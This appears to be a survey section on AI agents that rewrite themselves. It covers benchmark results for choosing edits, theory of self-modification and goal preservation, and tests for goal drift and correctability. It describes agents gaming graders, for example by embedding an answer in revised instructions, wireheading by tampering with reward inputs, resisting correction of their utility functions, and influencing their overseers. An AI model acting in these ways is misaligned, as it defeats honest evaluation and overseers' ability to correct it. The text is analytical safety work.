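An agent can do less testing by running only the most promising edits. In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, Darzi, Balija and He (2026) began each run by generating 96 edits and testing each one four times on 16 tasks. They used the results to fit a linear formula that predicts an edit's success from the parent agent's success rate and eight numbers that summarise the edit's text. The agent then searched for 24 rounds. In each round, it proposed eight edits and tested only the one with the highest predicted score.

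They compared this with the Huxley machine's way of choosing parents and with a formula that used only the parent's success rate. Every method had the same number of trials, about 8,500 on HumanEval+ (a set of short programming tasks) and 9,300 on Polyglot. The Huxley method could test 144 to 176 edits in its search because it didn't need the initial 96. The table gives average scores over twelve runs, on tasks not used in the search.

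| Model and test | Original | Parent's rate only | Huxley selection | Edit predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | 81.2 | 84.2 | 85.1 | 87.0 |
| GPT-4o, Polyglot | 22.0 | 23.0 | 25.7 | 28.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval+ | 82.3 | 85.3 | 86.5 | 86.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Polyglot | 57.4 | 60.4 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

The predictor came first in all four cases, but its lead over Huxley selection was small. For GPT-4o on HumanEval+, the lead was 1.9 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.9 to 4.7. The predictions correlated only weakly with the measured results, with rank correlations between 0.18 and 0.34. Collecting the predictor's training data used about two-thirds or more of all the trials, so the method would be more attractive if an agent could reuse the same data for many searches.

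### Whether an edit repairs the failure that prompted it

These systems assume that studying a failure helps an agent fix it. One test of this assumption used the Darwin machine's public logs. When the machine bases an edit on a failed task, it picks that task at random from the parent's failures. The new agent should therefore solve the chosen task more often than the parent's other failed tasks if the diagnosis matters, and about equally often if it doesn't.

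Across 145 edits, the new agent solved the chosen task 12 times, compared with 16.4 expected by chance. The success rate was 8.3 per cent for chosen tasks and 11.6 per cent for the others, a difference that could be due to luck. The analysis had an 89 per cent chance of detecting an advantage of 8 percentage points, so a large effect is unlikely. The edits may still have been useful in general. Early in the main run, three different failures led to the same proposal to let the agent change a range of lines in a file.

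In controlled experiments, small models did respond to the failure they saw. Qwen3-4B revised its own instructions after seeing a question it had got wrong, along with the correct answer. In the first experiment, 14 of 27 revisions led it to answer that question correctly, compared with 7.6 expected by chance. A second experiment kept the question fixed and varied which failure the model saw. Qwen3-4B corrected its answer 20 percentage points more often after seeing its failure on that question than after seeing a similar one. For Phi-4-mini, the difference was 7 points and not statistically significant.

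In the first experiment, repairing the question lowered the model's total score by 19 points on average, because the revisions made 31 per cent of the right answers wrong. More than half of these new wrong answers were in the wrong format, ran out of space or had no final answer line, often because the model had rewritten the instruction about length and format. Revisions helped when many failures had a common cause. After He added faulty rules to the instructions, such as one to round results to the nearest ten, revisions raised the score by 5.4 points.

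An agent that checks only whether an edit fixed its target would have accepted many of the harmful revisions. To catch them, an agent also has to retest tasks the old version could already do.

### Warning signs

A score that rises only on the tests used for selection suggests that the agent is adapting to those tests, or that the optimizer's curse has inflated its best result. The Huxley scaffold in Liu and colleagues' experiment gained 27 points on Polyglot, the benchmark it evolved on, but lost 3 on SWE-bench Pro. A developer can check for this by holding out tasks that neither the editing agent nor the selection rule uses, as Darzi and colleagues did. These tasks stop being independent evidence once the developer uses them to choose between versions. Public benchmarks are also weaker evidence because the language model may have seen the problems in training, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

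Some gains come from exploiting the grader. One of the revisions in He's first experiment included "Answer: 11", the solution to the question the model had just seen. A test that repeated this question would count the revision as a repair. Weak graders can also reward agreement instead of correctness. *Socratic-SWE* (2026) describes R-Zero, a training method that treats the majority answer as right. On SWE-bench Verified, R-Zero gained 0.6 points in the first round, then fell to 0.8 points below the original agent. Socratic-SWE's own method gained 3.6, 5.8 and 7.8 points over three rounds. A developer can keep the grader out of the agent's reach and also read a sample of the newly solved tasks to see how the agent solved them.

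Other gains disappear when every method has the same computing budget. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 on HumanEval+, the edit predictor scored 86.6 per cent and Huxley selection 86.5. In He's second experiment, two eight-step revision loops and GEPA, an existing method for improving prompts, gained between 13 and 15 points when the instructions contained a faulty rule, but none gained as much as one point when they didn't.

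The computation needed to run the new agent matters as well as the computation needed to find it. Part of the Darwin machine's improvement came from making several attempts at each task and choosing the best, which takes more computation each time the agent runs. To find out what the rest of the rewrite contributed, a tester should give the original agent the same number of attempts and the same way of choosing among them.

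## Checking what the changed procedure will maximise

A rewrite can change what a procedure maximises, even if proofs and tests show that the new version scores higher on a given measure. Extra skill may then do harm. A chess program rewritten to capture as many pieces as possible would pass up checkmates to take pawns, and a deeper search would only help it find more captures. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns of this risk in agents that edit their own instructions or retrain their own models. Such an agent may drift towards a proxy, a measure that usually rises and falls with the goal but is not the goal itself.

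Whether an agent would choose such a change depends on how it values the future. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, compare three ways of valuing the future and prove what follows from each.

### Two models of self-modification

In both models, every action has one part that affects the world and another that affects the agent. In the first model, the agent chooses the policy it will use at the next step. In the second, it chooses its next utility function, and its next policy is whatever is optimal for that function. The agent can always keep its current policy or utility function.

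A policy here maps the agent's whole history to an action. An agent that learns from experience in a fixed way therefore follows a single policy, even though its behaviour changes. Self-modification means replacing that policy, including the way the agent learns.

Everitt and colleagues let the agent make almost any modification at any time. This exaggerates what real agents can do, but a proof of safety then also covers agents with fewer opportunities. The utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts later steps by a factor γ, so its expected total discounted utility is at most 1/(1 − γ).

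### Three ways of valuing the future

Let *u* be the agent's current utility function and π its current policy. Let *u*⁺ and π⁺ be the utility function and policy that an action *a* would install. Let *h* be the history so far and *h*′ the history after *a* and the next observation. The three kinds of agent value *a* as follows.

| Agent | Value of action *a* | Utility function used | Policy expected to act later |
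|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | E[*u*⁺(*h*′) + γV(*h*′, π)] | Future | Current |
| Ignorant | E[*u*(*h*′) + γV(*h*′, π)] | Current | Current |
| Realistic | E[*u*(*h*′) + γV(*h*′, π⁺)] | Current | Future |

V is the value of all later steps, calculated by the same rule. A hedonistic agent therefore judges each later step by the utility function it will have at that step, while the other two agents judge every step by their current utility function.

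Installing a utility function that gives every outcome a 1 is always optimal for a hedonistic agent, which then expects the maximum, 1/(1 − γ). Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess-playing agent that sends its moves through a text interface with a bug that lets it send a command setting its utility to 1 whatever happens. A hedonistic agent would send the command and lose interest in chess. It might then not care about being switched off, or care only about surviving to enjoy its new utility, which would make it hard to stop.

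An ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification because it assumes that its current policy will go on acting whatever it does. It gives the same value to two actions that have the same effect on the world but install different policies. The danger is that it could modify itself by accident. For example, a Mars rover that considers only the effect on its journey might drive into a rock and damage its own computer.

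A realistic agent makes only harmless modifications. If an action would install a policy that does worse, according to *u*, after some possible next observation, the agent foresees this and values the action less than the same action with the current policy kept. An optimal agent therefore does not take it. The same argument applies at every later step, so each later policy does as well as the first would have done, judged by the first utility function. A later policy could still act badly in situations that the agent's own choices never lead to. In the chess example, the agent foresees that it would stop trying to win if its utility were constant, so it does not use the bug.

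The theorem protects the utility function but not the information that goes into it. If *u* is the reward that the chess interface reports, a realistic agent may still tamper with the interface to make it report wins. This is a form of wireheading, named after experiments in which rats neglected food to stimulate their own brains. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes calculating utility from the agent's model of the world instead of directly from what it observes. In one example, the agent earns utility by predicting a variable that it can observe and that can change only every fourth step. Its average utility is 0.875 if it watches the variable but 0.5 if it overwrites its own observations and has to guess, so it prefers to see accurately. Hibbard shows this only for two small examples, and an agent that could predict the world perfectly without watching it would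 no longer have this reason to keep its observations accurate.

### A faster procedure with a proxy goal

Suppose that an agent answers requests from customers, and its utility is the number of problems it solves. It now solves 6 an hour and closes a request only when it has solved the problem. With a discount factor of 0.99 an hour, carrying on is worth 6 × 100 = 600. (Using whole numbers instead of utilities between 0 and 1 changes only the scale.)

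A proposed rewrite would let the agent close 10 requests an hour from the next hour on, but would change its goal to closing requests. The new version would sometimes close a request with a plausible reply that solves nothing. If it solves only 4 problems an hour, the rewrite is worth 6 + 0.99 × 400 = 402 under the current utility function and 6 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 996 under the new one. The table compares this rewrite with two others.

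| Rewrite | Closed per hour | Solved per hour | Hedonistic value | Ignorant value | Realistic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Faster, same goal | 10 | 10 | 996 | 600 | 996 |
| Faster, proxy goal | 10 | 4 | 996 | 600 | 402 |
| Faster, proxy goal, more careful | 10 | 7 | 996 | 600 | 699 |

In the hedonistic column, we assume that the agent foresees both its new goal and its faster behaviour. Everitt and colleagues leave the change in behaviour out of their formula, but they note that their result holds whether or not they include it.

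The hedonistic agent accepts the harmful rewrite and values it as highly as the genuine improvement, while the realistic agent refuses it. The ignorant agent can't tell any of the four options apart, so it may accept the harmful rewrite or miss the useful one.

In the last row, a realistic agent accepts a proxy goal if the faster version would still solve more problems than the present one, so an agent that judges rewrites by its current utility function may still replace that function. The agent also has to predict how its successor will rewrite itself. Suppose that, an hour later, the successor could install a second rewrite that closes 20 requests an hour and solves 2. The original agent would refuse this rewrite, but the successor would accept it because it values closed requests. The first rewrite is then worth 6 + 0.99 × 7 + 0.99² × 200, or about 209. An agent that looked only one rewrite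 ahead would value it at 699, which is a serious mistake.

### Why agents would protect their goals

Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification. A system that changes its goal will then work towards something else, which is usually a poor outcome by its present goal. Omohundro (2009) gives the example in *AGI-08 Talk* of an agent that loves books until an arsonist persuades it to adopt the goal of burning them. For the same reason, *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) calls the utility function the most precious part of a system.

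Omohundro allowed three exceptions. A utility function might refer to itself, for instance by rewarding the agent for the time that its stored utility function equals zero. Storing the function might take so much memory that the agent gains by deleting parts it will never need. An agent might also change its goals to influence others, for example by adding a desire for revenge that deters attacks.

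Hibbard turned the main argument into a proof. The agent chooses an action and its next policy together, and uses its present utility function to value policies, including their later self-modifications. For another policy to be strictly better than keeping the current one, it would have to be better after at least one possible observation. This is impossible because the current policy already picks the best available combination of action and next policy after every observation.

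The proof also assumes that the discount factor is constant, that the environment cannot read or alter the agent's program, and that the agent changes policy only for a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues dropped the last assumption. Their theorem covers every optimal policy of a realistic agent, including those that break ties by modifying themselves. Hibbard's result shows only that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself, which is also true for ignorant agents.

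Both proofs concern a perfectly rational agent, which would not benefit from a faster search or a better evaluation function. The rewrites an engineer cares about are useful only to agents with limited computation, which the proofs do not cover.

Philosophers have also questioned whether rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes instrumental rationality as adopting suitable means to one's ends. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that an agent can drop a goal without being instrumentally irrational. The agent takes the means the goal requires while it has the goal, and no longer needs to take them once it drops the goal, so it never fails to pursue a goal it has.

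A critic in a LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* replies with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button to keep it. The critic thinks she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall then and must press the button to get one.

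The critic is right about an agent that wants the wall to be blue on the second day regardless of what it will want by then. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent is one example. But an agent can take means to its ends without valuing the future in this way, and a programmer could write such an agent. Someone who judges a rewrite therefore can't assume that a more intelligent procedure will keep its goal, and has to find out how the procedure values the future.

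In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow reaches a more modest version of Omohundro's conclusion. If an agent's desires are chosen at random, rational choice makes it somewhat more likely to preserve them, but there are exceptions. In one, an agent wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing the left button changes its desire to pressing the right one, and pressing the right button changes it back. Over ten rounds, an agent that starts with the left button and follows its desires presses that button five times, while an agent that refused to let its desire change would never press it.

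### Agents that optimise imperfectly

In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) drop the assumptions of perfect optimisation and perfect knowledge. They consider four imperfections and ask how much of the value attainable from step *t* onward an agent can lose.

The first is imperfect choice. The agent's initial policy may fall short of the best possible value by up to ε. In the worst case, the expected loss at step *t* is

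min(ε / γ^(*t*−1), 1/(1 − γ)).

The loss that the agent will tolerate from step *t* onwards grows exponentially with *t*, until it equals all the value available. Discounting reduces a loss of δ from step *t* onwards to γ^(*t*−1)δ at the start, and the agent will tolerate the loss if the result is no more than ε. With γ = 0.99, the total value available is 100. If ε is 0.1, the agent may choose a series of policies that work perfectly for almost 690 steps and then do nothing useful ever again, because the plan's value at the start is within 0.1 of the best plan's.

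Heavier discounting speeds up the decline. If the initial error is a thousandth of the maximum value, the agent can lose everything after about 6,900 steps when γ is 0.999, but after only 66 when γ is 0.9.

The bound also applies only on average. Suppose one observation has a probability of 0.001, and the agent installs a policy that fails completely after it. With γ = 0.99, this reduces the expected value by only 0.099, so an agent with an ε of 0.1 may accept the policy. But if the observation occurs, the agent loses 99 of the 100 units.

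The other three imperfections affect what the agent knows:

- Its utility function may be wrong by up to ε at each step, which can lose it 2ε/(1 − γ). The error can make its chosen policy look better by ε/(1 − γ) and the best policy look worse by the same amount.
- Its model may give the wrong probabilities for the next observation, by up to ε. The loss is then at most 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)).
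- Its discount factor may be too low, so that it gives up large later gains for smaller early ones.

If the agent otherwise optimises perfectly, these losses do not grow as it modifies itself. It keeps choosing what is best according to its slightly wrong knowledge, so it has no reason to install a policy that looks worse. The table gives the worst-case losses when the correct discount factor is 0.99, which makes the maximum value 100.

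| Imperfection | At the start | After 460 steps | After 690 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices within 0.1 of the best value | 0.1 | 10 | 100 |
| Utility wrong by 0.001 a step | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Probabilities wrong by 0.001 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Discount factor of 0.98 | 42 | 42 | 42 |

A loss that stays constant can still be large. A small error in the model matters much more than an equally small error in the utility function, because wrong predictions compound over many steps. An engineer may therefore do better to improve the model if the agent is short-lived, but should worry more about imperfect choices if the agent will rewrite itself for years.

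Tětek and colleagues contrast the exponential loss with the constant loss ε of an agent that can't modify itself. The comparison assumes the fixed agent stays within ε of the best value in every situation. A fixed program that is within ε only at the start could also contain an instruction to stop working after 690 steps. Self-modification is dangerous here because it lets an agent replace a procedure that is reliable everywhere with one that looks good only when judged from the present.

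How much the growing loss matters depends on why the agent discounts. If its owner cares as little about distant steps as the discounting implies, the total loss is never more than ε by the owner's standard. Tětek and colleagues think designers are more likely to add discounting to make the calculations manageable, while still caring about the long run. In that case the agent may sacrifice the long-term results the designers care about.

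These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that typical agents decline this quickly. Their analysis also leaves out people who might notice the decline and correct it. They suggest studying agents whose errors are random and usually small, for example with Ortega and colleagues' information-theoretic model.

### Uncertainty about one's own values

A realistic agent protects its utility function even if the designer made a mistake in it. Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent will resist attempts to correct the mistake. Researchers call the opposite property, a willingness to accept correction, corrigibility.

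Suppose an assistant is about to sort an archive. There is a 60 per cent chance that its owner wants the files sorted by date and a 40 per cent chance that the owner wants them sorted by topic. If the assistant's goal is "sorted by date", it expects a utility of 1 if nobody interferes and 0.6 if it lets the owner choose its goal, so it will avoid the owner. If its goal is "sorted the way the owner wants", it expects 0.6 if it goes ahead by date and 1 if it asks first.

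The second assistant changes its plans when it hears the answer, but its utility function stays the same. This is usually the better design when the owner's values are uncertain. If the utility function itself changes as the agent learns, a realistic agent has a reason to stop the learning, because it judges the future by its current utility function. It may also stop exploring its environment if exploration looks wasteful given its current beliefs.

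The second assistant is still not entirely safe, since it might find it easier to change what the owner wants than to sort the files. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that an agent can treat the people who set and enforce its goals as one more part of the environment to influence. It describes two designs from later work by Everitt, Hutter, Kumar and Krakovna that remove the incentive to tamper with rewards. In one, the agent judges future outcomes by its current reward function. In the other, the agent is evaluated counterfactually, so it gains nothing by influencing the feedback.

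### Bargains with others

An agent may also gain from changing its utility function because others respond to the change. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a game in which a player, Alice, can be nice or mean. The agent promises to reward her if she is nice. But once she has been nice, rewarding her would only lower the agent's utility. Alice expects it to break the promise, so she is mean.

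Suppose Alice's niceness is worth 10 to the agent, her meanness is worth 0, and giving her the promised reward lowers the agent's utility by 3. The agent gets 0 if she doesn't trust it. If it visibly gives itself a penalty of 4 for breaking promises, it will prefer to give the reward, and Alice can rely on this. It then gets 10 − 3 = 7 by its old utility function, so a realistic agent should accept the change.

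This doesn't contradict the two proofs. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent's observations don't depend on how it has modified itself, and Hibbard assumes that the environment can't read the agent's program. Neither assumption holds here, because Alice reads the program and acts on what she finds.

Miller and colleagues give three conditions that probably account for most changes of this kind. The agent must expect to do better by its old utility function, care how others treat it, and have a utility function that others can at least partly observe. An agent much more powerful than everyone else does not need to bargain, but one that competes with many equals for survival might gradually trade away almost all its original goals.

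The third condition is hard to meet because an agent could pretend to have changed, or hide a routine that restores its old goals once it has what it wants. A reputation for honesty can sometimes achieve the same result without changing the utility function. So before accepting such a bargain, an owner should check that the other side can verify the change and that a simple contract or penalty would not work instead.

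### Preferences that change with time

Discounting can make an agent disagree with its later selves even if nothing else about it changes. Suppose the agent divides a reward by one plus the number of days it has to wait, and will choose between 6 units on day 10 and 10 units on day 11.

| When the agent compares them | 6 units on day 10 | 10 units on day 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 6/11 = 0.55 | 10/12 = 0.83 |
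| Day 10 | 6/1 = 6 | 10/2 = 5 |

On day 0 the agent wants to wait for the larger reward, but on day 10 it will take the smaller one. If it foresees this, it has a reason to modify itself before day 10. Hibbard rules out this case in his proof by assuming a constant discount factor. With a factor of 0.8 a day, for example, the larger reward is worth a third more than the smaller one on every day up to day 10. According to Tětek and colleagues, such exponential discounting is the only rule that treats all dates alike and keeps preferences consistent over time.

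The agent could bind itself to wait, or it could change its discounting to a constant factor of 0.8. Changing the discounting is more flexible. If the agent learns on day 10 that the larger reward has only an even chance of arriving, waiting is worth 0.8 × 0.5 × 10 = 4, so the agent should take the 6 units, which it couldn't do if it had bound itself to wait.

Calculation alone can't settle whether the earlier or the later self is right. On day 10, the unmodified agent would rate the change as a loss. A machine's owner can settle this by deciding which discounting reflects what they want, but people have no such outside authority over their future preferences. A person might still reasonably guard against a change in preferences that comes only from a reward being close, while allowing one that comes from learning something new.

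### Testing for a changed goal

Most current AI agents have no explicit utility function that an engineer could compare before and after a rewrite, so the engineer has to infer their goals from their behaviour. Ordinary tests are poor at distinguishing the intended goal from a good proxy, because the two agree in most cases. If solving a request and closing it differ in only 2 per cent of cases, a test on 200 requests contains about four that distinguish the two goals. The engineer can learn more by choosing 200 requests that an easy reply would close without solving the problem.

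The engineer should also score both versions by the original measure, which in the earlier example means counting solved problems instead of closed requests.

*SAHOO* (2026) proposes watching for gradual changes with a "Goal Drift Index", which combines several signals, including changes in a model's vocabulary and in how it organises its answers. The index raises a warning when it exceeds a threshold set during calibration. These signals take little computation to collect, but a model's style can change while its goal stays the same, and vice versa. The index is therefore better for deciding when to investigate than for approving a rewrite.

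Another check is whether people can still correct the new version. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* that an agent can keep performing well while its self-modifications make it less responsive to correction. Suppose each correction removes half of the remaining error in some behaviour, so that five corrections remove 97 per cent. If a rewrite reduces the share removed each time to 5 per cent, five corrections remove only 23 per cent, although the agent's ordinary test scores may be unchanged. An engineer can test for this by giving the old and new versions the same small set of corrections and comparing how much their behaviour changes, including in cases the corrections did not mention.

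A rewrite that passes these checks may still lead to a later one that fails them, as in the example with two rewrites. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that guarantees need rechecking whenever the process that chooses successors changes. The survey says that changes to an agent's goals should require human authorisation. It cites experiments in which alignment shifted over a limited series of updates, and treats the effects of longer series as an open question.
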